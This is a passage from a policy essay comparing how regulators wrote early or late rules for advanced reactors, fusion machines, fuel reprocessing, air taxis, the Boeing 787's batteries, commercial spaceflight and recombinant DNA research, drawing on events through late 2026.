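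The order may also weaken the reasons for choosing Part 53. On 2 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, Power Magazine reports. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* came about two months after Part 53 took effect and would amend it, along with Parts 50 and 52. In May the agency had proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors and others with similarly low risks. A developer starting work in late 2026 could choose among several sets of rules but couldn't be sure what most of them would require by the time it applied.

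Meanwhile, the NRC lost 357 people and hired 72 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, a net loss of 285 at an agency that expected to use about 2,450 staff-years of work that year. The losses had slowed by the third quarter, when 68 people left and 55 joined. Staff losses matter particularly for Part 53 because it relies on expert reviewers to judge each company's safety case. If reviews under Part 53 are slow or careless, the cause may be the shortage of experienced reviewers more than the wording of the rule.

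### Using evidence from federal demonstration reactors

On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalized another rule that came from the executive order (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). If the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized and tested a reactor, a company that later wants to sell the same design commercially can cite that authorization to the NRC as evidence that the safety features work. Applicants under Parts 50, 52 and 53 can use this option.

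The company must explain how the authorization satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the first approval. A design tested at a remote federal site, for example, would need a new analysis before anyone built it beside a factory. According to the NRC rule, the executive order is meant to limit the NRC's review to such new risks, without reopening those the other department has dealt with.

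This partly answers Lyman's call for prototypes, since a company could cite a working reactor. It also gives developers a reason to build one before applying for a commercial licence. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) mentions Army and Air Force plans to buy very small reactors, which could supply the data. The usefulness of that data depends largely on how long the reactor has run and how carefully the department examined it. A few months of operation can expose a faulty pump but reveal little about corrosion over the 40 years for which TerraPower intends to license Kemmerer.

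The NRC also learns less from a design if another department reviews it first. In 2007 the commissioners wanted to take a real reactor through licensing so that their staff would learn what a general rule should contain. Under the 2026 rule, the staff may see the finished authorization without having worked through the problems that led to it. Oddly, a developer whose reactor the Army has tested can cite the Army's approval in a Part 53 application, but TerraPower, which went to the NRC first, couldn't directly cite its NRC permit.

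## Fusion machines and fuel reprocessing: two rules begun before the commercial plants

In 2009, two years after it postponed its general rule for advanced reactors, the NRC took a similar view of fusion. It claimed authority over commercial fusion devices but told its staff not to spend heavily on a rulebook until commercial use became more predictable. States have since licensed the first commercial fusion plants, and the NRC has proposed a fusion rule. In 2009 the NRC was also working on a rule for plants that reprocess spent reactor fuel, because companies had said they wanted to build them. It dropped that rule in 2021, when no company was ready to apply.

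### Three ways to license a fusion machine

Fission reactors split heavy atoms, usually of uranium. Fusion machines join light ones, such as forms of hydrogen, and the reaction stops if the equipment fails to keep the fuel hot and dense enough. The NRC also expects fusion machines to need no emergency cooling after shutdown, so the accident that dominated the licensing of water-cooled reactors is not a serious concern for them.

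Fusion has other hazards. Many designs use or produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that soaks into the machine's structure. Neutrons from the reaction also make the surrounding materials radioactive, and this radioactivity builds up as the machine runs.

Congress's 2019 order for an advanced reactor rule covered fusion too, so the commissioners asked their staff how to regulate it. The NRC's *Fusion Machine* page summarizes the three options that the staff presented in January 2023:

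- treat fusion machines as "utilization facilities", the legal category for reactors;
- treat their owners as users of *byproduct material*, a category that includes material made radioactive in particle accelerators, under the existing Part 30 rules;
- start with Part 30, but write criteria for deciding which designs are hazardous enough to need reactor-style regulation.

The staff recommended the third option, but in April 2023 the commissioners unanimously chose the second. The law firm Pillsbury had campaigned for the second option alongside the Fusion Industry Association. Its *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Unanimously Votes To Separate Fusion Energy Regulation* gives the developers' case that reactor rules deal with problems specific to fission and might overregulate fusion, while Part 30 already covers technologies as different as portable gauges and large irradiators.

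The third option would have provided a stricter route for an unusually dangerous machine, but developers could not have been sure which route they would have to take until the NRC wrote the criteria. The commissioners instead told the staff to report back if a future design presented hazards well beyond those of current ones. This made it fairly clear to today's developers which rules they would face and left most of the uncertainty to developers of more unusual designs. In 2024 Congress strengthened the decision by defining all radioactive material that fusion machines produce as byproduct material.

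### What the 2026 proposal requires

The NRC published its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines*, on 26 February 2026. An applicant would have to describe the machine in general terms and summarize its operating and emergency procedures for radiation safety. It would also have to explain who is responsible for radiation safety, how it trains staff, how it inspects and maintains equipment, and how it tracks radioactive material. Normally, it would also have to submit an environmental report.

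Existing radiation dose limits would still apply. If an accidental release could expose someone outside the site to more than 1 rem, the applicant would need an off-site emergency plan. The requirements don't mention magnets or lasers and don't prescribe a fuel, so companies with very different machines could all use them.

The NRC didn't try to cover every conceivable machine. It wrote the rule for "near-term" designs, a term that refers to their hazards and has nothing to do with a date. All the approaches now under development share these features, according to the agency:

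- They contain no fissile material, so a fission chain reaction is impossible.
- The fusion reaction stops without anyone's intervention if something goes wrong.
- The machine needs no active cooling after shutdown to keep its radioactive material contained.
- A credible accident would give workers and the public only low doses, for example under 1 rem off site.
- The machine needs working equipment, such as heaters or fuel injectors, to sustain fusion.

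Defining the class by its hazards is a sensible way to write a rule before seeing the designs. A machine that confines its fuel in a new way can still belong to the class, while one that surrounds its fuel with enriched uranium would fall outside it. But the fourth feature depends partly on a forecast, so a developer can't be certain that its machine qualifies until it has worked out how much radioactive material could escape.

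The proposal also doesn't provide for approving a standard design or for mass production, though some developers may want to sell such machines. Congress asked the NRC for a separate report on licensing mass-manufactured machines.

### Hazards the rule leaves for later

An applicant whose machine doesn't fit the standard descriptions, for example because it uses flowing liquid metal in place of fixed shielding, could instead describe the difference, explain why the machine would still be safe, and supply whatever else the NRC had asked for in talks before the application. The applicant wouldn't need an exemption, but it couldn't tell from the rule what the NRC would ask for.

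Part 30 already lets the NRC demand more information from any applicant and attach conditions to a licence. The NRC relies on these powers for hazards it can't yet specify. For example, its security rules list the radioactive materials that need extra protection against theft. Neutrons in a fusion machine could produce others, depending on what the machine is made of. The NRC says it doesn't yet know enough to list these, so it would decide how to protect them case by case.

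Waste has caused more argument. American disposal rules sort low-level waste into classes using tables based on the waste officials expected in the early 1980s. Several commenters warned that the tables may omit important materials from fusion machines, and in 2022 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested revising them. The NRC has declined to do so for now because developers have not chosen many of the machines' structural materials, so nobody knows which radioactive products will matter most.

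The NRC proposed a performance-based requirement in the meantime. A licensee could show that its waste matches the general description of an existing class. Otherwise, it would have to use a disposal site whose assessment shows that someone who later dug into the waste by accident would receive no more than 0.5 rem a year. This lets the NRC set a safety limit without guessing what the waste will contain, but someone still has to do the analysis before the waste can be disposed of.

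Part 30 suits fusion in general, but some existing requirements fit it badly. A licensee must report a loss of more than 10 millicuries of tritium if it is still missing after 30 days. The NRC says a commercial machine could hold over a million curies, so the rule would require its owner to detect a loss of one part in a hundred million. Walls and components absorb tritium, and nobody can measure it that precisely. One state has already exempted a licensee from its version of the rule. The NRC asked commenters whether to raise the threshold, which suggests that an exemption for a real machine helped the agency find a fault in its general rule.

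### States license the first plants

The federal rule will have a smaller role than Part 53 because states do most of this licensing. National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) explains that 40 "Agreement States" have taken over about 90 percent of the country's nuclear materials licences. States have regulated laboratory fusion machines for more than 25 years. When the NRC adopts a rule that states must match, they have three years to do so.

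Some states haven't waited for new rules. In June 2026 Washington's health department used its existing rules to issue two licences for Helion's Orion plant, covering radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions. World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026) reports Helion's claim to be the first company with the approvals it needs to build and operate a fusion power plant. The department had licensed Helion's earlier fusion work, and the company's chief executive, David Kirtley, credited that long history for the approvals.

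Tennessee instead wrote its own fusion rule, which took effect on 9 June. By early September it had licensed Type One Energy's Bull Run site, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026). Washington's licence, issued within about three months of Tennessee's, shows that a developer could get one without a special rule. The similar timing is weak evidence about which approach is faster, because the companies and their machines differ. Tennessee may also have to revise its rule once the NRC finishes the federal one.

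The NRC took comments until 27 May. It had once planned to publish the final rule in October 2026, according to NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power*, but had apparently not done so by late November. Nuclear Newswire's *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* (2026) describes a separate NRC proposal, published in May, to amend the underlying rules for licensing byproduct material in general. Developers were promised certainty because fusion would be regulated under familiar rules, but those rules may now change.

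The expected savings from the fusion rule are modest. In its *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2026), the NRC estimated benefits of $2.24 million and costs of $858,000, discounted at 7 percent a year. Applicants would receive about 90 percent of the benefits. The states would save $177,000 but spend $544,000 to change their own regulations. If the benefits are proportional to the number of machines and the costs are fixed, the rule would break even at about 38 percent of the number the NRC expects.

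The net savings are about a hundredth of what the NRC estimated for Part 53. Fusion companies have less to gain from a new rule because the old one already suits them fairly well.

### A reprocessing rule with no applicant

Reprocessing separates spent reactor fuel into material for new fuel and material for disposal. Other countries have commercial plants, but none operates in the United States. In 2006 the federal government launched the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, partly to establish reprocessing at home. The NRC's *Reprocessing* page describes what followed.

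In 2007 the commissioners told their staff to look for gaps in the existing rules. Congress soon cut the partnership's funding, but in mid-2008 two companies told the NRC they intended to seek a licence, and a third supported new rules without promising to apply. The staff therefore switched from rules for the government's planned facilities to a general framework for commercial ones. In 2009 they identified 23 gaps, including general design criteria, operator qualifications, waste classification and methods for estimating accident risk.

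The staff first considered expanding Part 70, which covers facilities that handle certain nuclear materials. In 2011 it instead recommended a new part with technology-neutral requirements for plants that could process about 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Two years later it estimated that closing the regulatory gaps would take about 57 staff-years, plus $12 million. The commissioners approved developing a rule but limited the work for the time being to methods for estimating accident risk. Under one preliminary schedule, two employees would work on the rule each year, and at that rate 57 staff-years of work would take more than 28 years.

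The NRC suspended work on the reprocessing rule in 2016 because money was short and companies seemed to have lost interest. At a public meeting in March 2020, industry representatives still wanted a clear and stable framework, but none planned to apply in the foreseeable future. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, later said that existing facilities shouldn't have to pay fees for the work. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the rule, partly because reprocessing could help spread nuclear weapons.

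The American Nuclear Society made the best argument for continuing. It said the lack of a suitable framework was a barrier to new reactor designs, so the absence of applicants didn't prove that nobody needed a rule. That may be true of some companies, but when the NRC asked developers of advanced reactors, it found little interest in reprocessing within the next 10 to 20 years, even among those whose designs might eventually use recycled fuel.

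In *Spent Fuel Reprocessing* (2021), the NRC announced that it was stopping work on the rule, which it estimated would cost $2.5 million to finish. The notice doesn't explain why this was so much less than the 2013 estimate. Neither the notice nor the agency's history of the project gives the amount the NRC had already spent.

Even $2.5 million is hard to justify when the first applicant may be 15 years away. Suppose the rule would save that applicant and the NRC $20 million. Discounted at 7 percent a year, that saving is worth about $7.2 million today, so the chance of an application has to be at least 35 percent for the expected saving to cover the cost of the rule. The chance would have to be higher if the rule might go out of date before then.

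Stopping the rulemaking also did little harm because nobody could open a plant without a licence. An applicant could use Part 50 and request exemptions, and the NRC said it could draw on its list of gaps when deciding on those requests. Hanson, the agency's chairman, agreed in *Discontinuation of Rulemaking* that the effort was not justified, but wanted the staff to keep watching the industry and the Department of Energy.

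Interest returned within five years. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh told members of Congress in April 2026 that the agency was working on ways to license reprocessing and would "be ready". On 18 June the NRC proposed broader changes to its materials rules. These would include a streamlined route for reprocessing plants, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). Exchange Monitor reports that companies could choose Part 70 instead of the two-step procedure in Part 50. In late October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* still described these changes as a proposal.

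The NRC thus returned to the part of its regulations that its staff had considered expanding in 2009. It also asked for comments on operator qualifications and waste management, which both raise problems from the old list.

### Why the fusion rule was easier to write

Both industries looked promising when the NRC began writing the rules. Two companies had said they would apply to reprocess fuel, which required little more than a letter. The fusion companies have spent money on machines. The NRC counted 29 such companies in the United States, several of them already building facilities to test their designs, and Helion had finished its assembly building by June 2026. Most of these companies may still fail, but the rule will be useful if only a fraction of them succeed.

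The NRC could also predict more from physics about fusion than about reprocessing. It can expect the fusion reaction to stop in an accident, whoever built the machine, but it can't deduce the hazards of waste or tritium that way. NS Energy's article, written before the rule was published, put the expected tritium at a commercial plant below 100 grams. By 2026, companies had told the NRC to expect about 5 to 10 million curies, or roughly 500 to 1,000 grams. A limit based on the earlier figure might already have been wrong.

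Reprocessing plants handle fissile material, and their accident risks depend heavily on the process and the equipment. The NRC spent three years on methods for estimating those risks without a firm design to apply them to. A general rule would have been hard to write even if more companies had wanted one.

The condition of the existing rules mattered just as much. For fusion, the NRC could add definitions, a list of application contents and a waste provision to rules that states were already using. For reprocessing, it found 23 gaps in its existing rules and at one point planned a new part of its regulations. The 2026 proposal is far less ambitious. If it proves sufficient, much of the planned work was unnecessary. Otherwise, the first applicant will probably have to settle the remaining gaps with the NRC while its application is under review.

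## Aircraft and human spaceflight: what happens while regulators wait

Like a reprocessing plant, an air taxi needs a regulator's approval before it can operate commercially. A company that sells rides into space from the United States also needs a licence, but Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from requiring most protections for the people on board.

### One European rule for air taxis

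In 2017 developers began asking the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to certify a new kind of aircraft, mostly electric vertical take-off and landing models (eVTOLs). Many companies planned to use them as air taxis for a few passengers. EASA had separate rulebooks for small aeroplanes and small helicopters, and most of the new aircraft didn't fit either.

When an aircraft has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, an aviation authority normally writes a *special condition*, an extra requirement for that feature. EASA used a special condition to write a complete rulebook for a whole class of aircraft. It published a draft in October 2018, answered more than 1,000 comments, and issued the final version on 2 July 2019. NBAA (2019), an American business aviation association, called it the first certification standards from any authority for such aircraft.

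EASA's *Special Condition Vertical Take-Off and Landing (VTOL) Aircraft* (2019) explains the choice. The agency had looked at more than 150 proposed aircraft, which had little in common except vertical take-off and propulsion spread over several units. Starting from the aeroplane rules for some and the helicopter rules for others would have set different safety targets for companies competing for the same passengers. Patrick Ky, who headed the agency, also promised "clarity for future manufacturers and their investors" in EASA's *First building block to enable safe VTOL operation and new air mobility* (2019). This is the usual case for writing the rule first, although EASA already had more than 150 proposals to inform its rule.

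The rule covers aircraft with up to nine passenger seats that use more than two rotors or other lifting units to take off. It doesn't require electric motors. An aircraft that carries paying passengers or flies over a city must be able to continue to a suitable landing site after a failure. The chance of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft for other uses need only be able to make a controlled emergency landing, and those with six or fewer passenger seats have a looser limit on that chance.

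Tauszig, who works at EASA, describes in *Special Condition VTOL* (2024) how the agency tested the one-in-a-billion figure. In its simulations of flights within a city, equipment failures at that rate killed 0.83 passengers per billion passenger-kilometres, compared with European figures of 2.7 for cars and 0.23 for buses. With a limit ten times looser, the simulated rate was 8.3, about three times the figure for cars.

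Even the strict limit may leave air taxis more dangerous than cars, because the car figure includes every cause of death while the simulation includes only random equipment failures. Tauszig notes that operational causes are thought to make the total in conventional aviation about ten times worse. If that were true of air taxis, 0.83 would become about 8.3. EASA would have liked a stricter limit, but engineers find smaller probabilities difficult to analyse.

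Tauszig's example shows how one rule can fit different designs. Suppose an aircraft has eight independent batteries, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in an hour of flight. The chance that two particular batteries both fail is about one in 100 million, which is above the limit, so the developer must show that the aircraft can still reach a landing site without those two. Three failures are improbable enough to ignore. A developer with less reliable batteries would have to allow for more failures, and one with a different power source would make the same calculation for it.

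EASA left the tests and calculations it would accept to separate documents called means of compliance. sUAS News' *EASA second publication of means of compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2022) covers the second set, published more than three years after the rule. By mid-2024 EASA had issued four sets, and an industry working group had published 16 technical standards and was preparing 14 more. EASA had also revised the special condition, partly to bring it closer to the FAA's requirements. A company that began designing in 2019 knew the safety target but had to wait years for much of the detail, so Europe's approach was closer to setting principles first than to writing a full rulebook early.

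### The American change of route

The United States had an early rule of its own, which later hindered the aircraft it covered. In 1997 the FAA defined a category called powered-lift, for aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. It created a pilot rating for them but never wrote airworthiness standards or operating rules. According to *DOT*, a 2023 article in FLYING magazine, civilian pilots could qualify only with experience in civilian powered-lift aircraft, but none had been certified. FAA regulations also didn't allow powered-lift aircraft to carry passengers commercially.

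FAA staff disagreed about how to certify winged eVTOLs. Some wanted to certify them as small aeroplanes, with special conditions for their novel features. Others wanted to treat them as a "special class" of powered-lift aircraft, for which the FAA would assemble criteria model by model from its existing rules. Managers preferred the aeroplane route and told developers to expect it. In 2021 they dropped an effort to allow commercial powered-lift flights and tried to abolish the powered-lift category. In spring 2022, after changes in senior staff, the agency switched to the powered-lift route.

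The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, reported in a June 2023 audit that the FAA had made limited progress for more than four years in deciding which route to use because its staff couldn't agree, and that the eventual change had surprised the industry. According to FLYING, FAA technical staff told the auditors that the agency would have stayed on schedule if it had finished its commercial powered-lift rule when it first tried, in 2017. The FAA replied that its internal discussions had not harmed the applicants. Smart Cities Dive reports that the agency rejected the auditors' account of those discussions but accepted their recommendations.

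The audit is better evidence against indecision than against reviewing designs individually. The FAA could have chosen the powered-lift route in 2018 and still written separate criteria for each model. But a published rule for the class would have given developers some protection, because the agency could much less easily have changed course without warning.

Between 2018 and March 2026, developers submitted 14 eVTOLs to the FAA, according to *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. By then the FAA had issued criteria for two of them, made by Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation, and had published guidelines for all powered-lift aircraft in July 2025. Four of the seven manufacturers GAO interviewed said the process was too unpredictable or varied too much between projects. FAA officials answered that some applicants had unrealistic timetables, and that some new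 companies had applied too early because they wanted certification documents to show investors.

The officials expected reviews to become easier after the first few. They were considering a dedicated eVTOL standard based on what they learned from those reviews, but had set no date for it. This is the designs-first approach as its advocates describe it, and the lack of a deadline is what worried Cortez.

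### Results by December 2026

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 2017 | 2018 or earlier |
| Requirements | One rule for the class, July 2019 | Criteria for 2 of 14 projects by March 2026 |
| Main change | Revised rule, June 2024 | New legal route, spring 2022 |
| General guidance | Four sets by mid-2024 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
| Passenger eVTOLs certified | Apparently none | None |

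Uber's air taxi division, which Joby later bought, originally expected to start service in 2023. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that the FAA had still not certified any eVTOL by 1 December 2026. Joby and Archer had moved their first passenger operations to 2027 (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026). The British company Vertical Aerospace, which is working with both EASA and the UK regulator, is aiming for certification in 2028. Its chief executive, Stuart Simpson, still expected the company to be the first in the world to meet that standard (CAPA, *Vertical Aerospace CEO*, 2026).

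China was first to certify a passenger eVTOL. In October 2023 its aviation authority approved EHang's EH216-S, a pilotless two-seater, under special conditions written for that model alone. A regulator can therefore approve an aircraft without first writing a rule for its whole class. This doesn't show that reviewing one model at a time is faster, because the Chinese requirements may have been easier to meet.

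Europe's early rule, then, has not produced earlier approvals. It may still have helped, but developers on the two continents differ greatly in how much money they have, and when a company runs out of money, there is no way to tell whether the rule would have sped up its approval. Joby held $2.2 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat*, and expected to spend about $400 million in the second half of the year. At that rate its money would last nearly three years. Two German developers, Lilium and Volocopter, became insolvent in late 2024. Vertical began a strategic review in September 2026, which often means that a company is considering a sale or new investors, and hired the investment bank Jefferies (AirPro News, *Vertical Aerospace Launches Strategic Review for Valo eVTOL*, 2026).

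Ky had hoped that a clear rule would reassure investors. But Joby raised billions under the less predictable regulator, so its investors evidently cared more about other things.

Engineering also limits the comparison. In late October 2026, Joby said it had finished 83 percent of its share of the work in the fourth of five certification stages, and that the FAA had finished 78 percent of its share. If this is right, the company still had a good deal to do, and the agency was only slightly behind. The figures cast doubt on an FAA employee's social media post, quoted by Hilotin in *eVTOL aircraft, aka air taxis, face delays in the US*, which said that the aircraft themselves work and that the delay comes from regulation, landing sites and pilot training.

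The FAA certifies electric aeroplanes that use ordinary runways under its long-established aeroplane rules, so they avoided the dispute over powered-lift. Yet GAO found that, as of March 2026, the FAA had not certified any electric aircraft that carries people, whether or not it needs a runway, so the dispute can't explain all of the delay.

Meanwhile, under an FAA pilot programme created in 2025, state and local governments work with companies to fly real missions with aircraft that are not yet certified. In July 2026, two of Beta Technologies' electric aeroplanes carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. The FAA says it will use what it learns from such flights to write rules. Flight experience can reveal things that a regulator misses when it reviews a design, as the FAA discovered with the Boeing 787.

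### The Boeing 787's batteries

The FAA wrote its battery rules for airliners when aircraft used older types, such as nickel-cadmium. For the 787, Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight but contain a flammable liquid and can overheat. In October 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for them that were largely performance-based. The most important one required a design that would prevent any "self-sustaining, uncontrolled" rise in temperature or pressure. Others dealt with escaping gases, corrosive fluids and the heat from a short circuit.

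Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, one caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed in an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of two or more failures in that time was about one in 20,000. The FAA grounded the aircraft until April.

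The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on the Boston fire in late 2014. A short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells had started a *thermal runaway*, in which heat causes reactions that produce more heat, and this had spread to the neighbouring cells. Boeing had assumed that a cell with an internal short circuit would release smoke without catching fire or setting off the others. It based this partly on a 2006 test in which the battery's manufacturer drove a nail into a cell. Boeing believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, and had carefully protected the battery against overcharging. The board blamed Boeing for failing to guard against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice that Boeing hadn't done so.

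The FAA had identified the right hazard in 2007. It then mistakenly accepted poor evidence that the battery met the requirement, even though its engineers had a real design to examine and almost four years before they certified the aircraft. A design review can't show how often a new kind of battery will fail in service, and regulators writing an early general rule would have lacked that information too.

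One drawback of writing requirements for a single aircraft was that later standards might not apply to it. In March 2008 RTCA, which develops aviation standards, published common tests for rechargeable lithium batteries, but Boeing didn't have to use them because the FAA had already settled the 787's special conditions. The FAA could have revised a general rule as such standards appeared, although it might still have exempted a design so close to completion.

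Boeing dropped the old assumption when it redesigned the battery system. It added insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, so that the 787 could survive a cell failure from any cause. In January 2014 a cell failed in another Japan Airlines 787, at Tokyo's Narita airport, but the damage did not spread to the rest of the battery. The safety board also recommended that the FAA bring in independent experts when it certifies new technology. Air taxis depend on much larger lithium batteries, and GAO reports that in March 2026 the FAA was still in the first phase of research on fighting fires in electric aircraft.

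### The ban on rules for people in spacecraft

The FAA licenses American commercial launches and can refuse one that endangers people on the ground. It has much less power to protect the people inside. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 requires a company to tell its passengers in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers who accept the risks sign a consent form. The FAA also has some rules on crew training and life support, adopted in 2006.

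Under the same act, the FAA may not regulate a spacecraft's design or operation to protect its occupants unless a design feature or operating practice has caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial human spaceflight, or contributed to an unplanned event on one that carried a high risk of such an injury. Congress wanted the industry to gain experience before the FAA wrote rules, and supporters call the ban a "learning period".

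The ban was due to end in December 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to October 2023, and then for a few months at a time. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 moved the date to 1 January 2028, 23 years after the ban began. The FAA will regain its power to make rules if Congress lets the ban expire, but so far Congress has always extended it.

### The accidents so far

The first fatal accident on a flight covered by the law happened on 31 October 2014. Scaled Composites was testing SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane it had built for Virgin Galactic, under an FAA permit. The plane could rotate its tail upwards to slow its return to Earth. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail too early, and the air forced it upwards and broke the plane apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot was seriously injured. In 2015 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company for not protecting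 the plane against a single human error. It also criticized the FAA, which had waived some of its requirements for analysing such errors.

This accident lifted the ban on rules for the features and practices that had caused it, but the FAA didn't issue a binding design rule. A rule about rotating tails would have affected almost nobody else. An exception that depends on past accidents tends to permit rules about the last failure, but the next vehicle may fail in a different way.

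In September 2022 an engine nozzle failed on Blue Origin's New Shepard, a rocket that had already taken people to the edge of space six times. The capsule's escape system fired and carried it clear of the rocket. The legal test for whether the FAA can write a rule refers to human spaceflights, and nobody was on board, so the failure probably didn't meet it. The same failure with passengers might well have met the test, although the FAA would have learned no more about the engine.

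### RAND's assessment and the case for another extension

Congress asked for an independent assessment of whether the industry was ready for safety rules. The research organization RAND published it in 2023 as *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* and recommended letting the ban expire that October. RAND found that companies had made some progress on voluntary safety standards, but slowly. It proposed that the FAA start by working with the industry in a rulemaking committee rather than issue a full rulebook at once. It also proposed that Congress give the FAA the staff and money for the work. The FAA set up such a committee in 2023, but Congress extended the ban.

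Supporters of an extension can point out that there are still few spacecraft and they have little in common. New Shepard is a capsule on a small rocket, SpaceShipTwo was dropped from an aircraft, and SpaceX's Dragon goes into orbit. Virgin Galactic retired its last SpaceShipTwo in June 2024 to focus on a new model, so a rule based on the old one might already fit badly. There are also few passengers, and they have chosen to take the risk, so waiting does little harm.

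Congress set the learning period in years, but how much the FAA learns depends on the number of flights. A one-in-100 chance of killing the passengers on each trip would be intolerable in an airliner. Yet a spacecraft with that risk would have about a two-in-three chance of completing 40 flights without a fatal accident, so such a record would prove very little. Regulators would learn more by examining the design and requiring reports of near misses, but the ban limits what they can demand to protect passengers.

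Consent also protects passengers less than it seems to, because few of them can judge a company's engineering. Some people do know how to write requirements for spacecraft. When NASA hired companies to fly its astronauts to the space station, it set a limit of one in 270 on the chance of losing the crew. NASA could enforce that limit because it was the customer and helped to pay for development. A short trip to the edge of space would need a different figure.

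The arguments for waiting are good reasons not to write detailed design rules yet, but they don't justify the ban, since the FAA could regain its power to regulate and still decide to wait. Companies fear that the FAA would act too soon, but Congress could reduce that risk by allowing only rules on hazard analysis and incident reporting at first. The delay would continue after the ban ended, because if the FAA began a rule in January 2028 and took three years, nobody would have to comply until 2031.

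By then the industry may be much larger. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the FAA expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035, though most will presumably carry satellites or other cargo. In November 2026 the agency proposed changes to its rules on aborting flights and on the danger from re-entering spacecraft, and it plans a broader overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027. Unless Congress changes the law first, the ban will still be in force during that overhaul.

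## Gene splicing and embryo research: whether an early rule can be changed

Congress set an end date for its ban on safety rules for people in spacecraft but has repeatedly postponed that date. Critics of early safety rules fear that a provisional rule will likewise stay in force after people know more about the technology. Two rules from biology help show whether that fear is justified. American officials wrote strict guidelines for gene splicing in 1976 and began loosening them within three years. Britain put a 14-day limit on growing human embryos into law in 1990, and it still applies.

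### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms and put the result, *recombinant DNA*, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to put off the most worrying experiments and called for an international meeting.

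About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 with little evidence to go on. They recommended matching the precautions for each experiment to its "perceived hypothetical risk" (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged that the new techniques had no practical application yet.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biomedical research, asked an advisory committee to turn this advice into detailed guidelines. Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organizers, wrote that the committee worked on them intensively for a year and a half. NIH issued them in June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. According to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar recommendations did. No accident had happened to prompt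 the change.

### How the guidelines treated one experiment

The guidelines combined two kinds of protection. *Physical containment* had four levels. The National Institutes of Health describes P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and P4 as one designed for dangerous pathogens, where researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits. *Biological containment* had three levels and meant using bacteria that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that biologists had grown for decades. For EK2, researchers had to weaken K-12 so that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under specified test conditions. An EK2 strain qualified as EK3 once tests in animals and people had confirmed its weakness.

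A biologist who wanted to insert random fragments of adult human DNA into *E. coli* needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. The committee considered this work especially risky because the fragments might include an undetected virus that could infect humans. Weakened bacteria alone were not enough, because a litre of culture can hold a trillion cells. Even if only one in 100 million survived, a spill could leave 10,000 alive.

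Few laboratories could meet these conditions. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to Britain to clone the human insulin gene in a military high-containment laboratory, but cloned rat insulin instead because rat DNA had contaminated its material. Scientists working with the company Genentech succeeded that year by building the gene chemically, which exempted them from the strictest containment. The guidelines had made one way of producing human insulin much harder than another.

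NIH also banned some experiments outright for the time being, including any deliberate release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment.

### The relaxations and the evidence for them

NIH first revised the guidelines substantially in December 1978, when it lowered the containment level for many experiments and exempted others. In January 1980 it moved most work with K-12 to P1 and EK1. The biologist with the human DNA, who had needed a P4 suite three and a half years earlier, could now use an ordinary laboratory and an ordinary laboratory strain. In 1981 NIH exempted most K-12 experiments.

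Several kinds of evidence suggested that gene splicing in K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, was less dangerous than feared. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from their intestines within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to spread from person to person. The same year, biologists discovered that genes in animals contain stretches that a cell must cut out before it can make a protein from the gene. Bacteria can't do this, so they would rarely make a working protein from raw human DNA.

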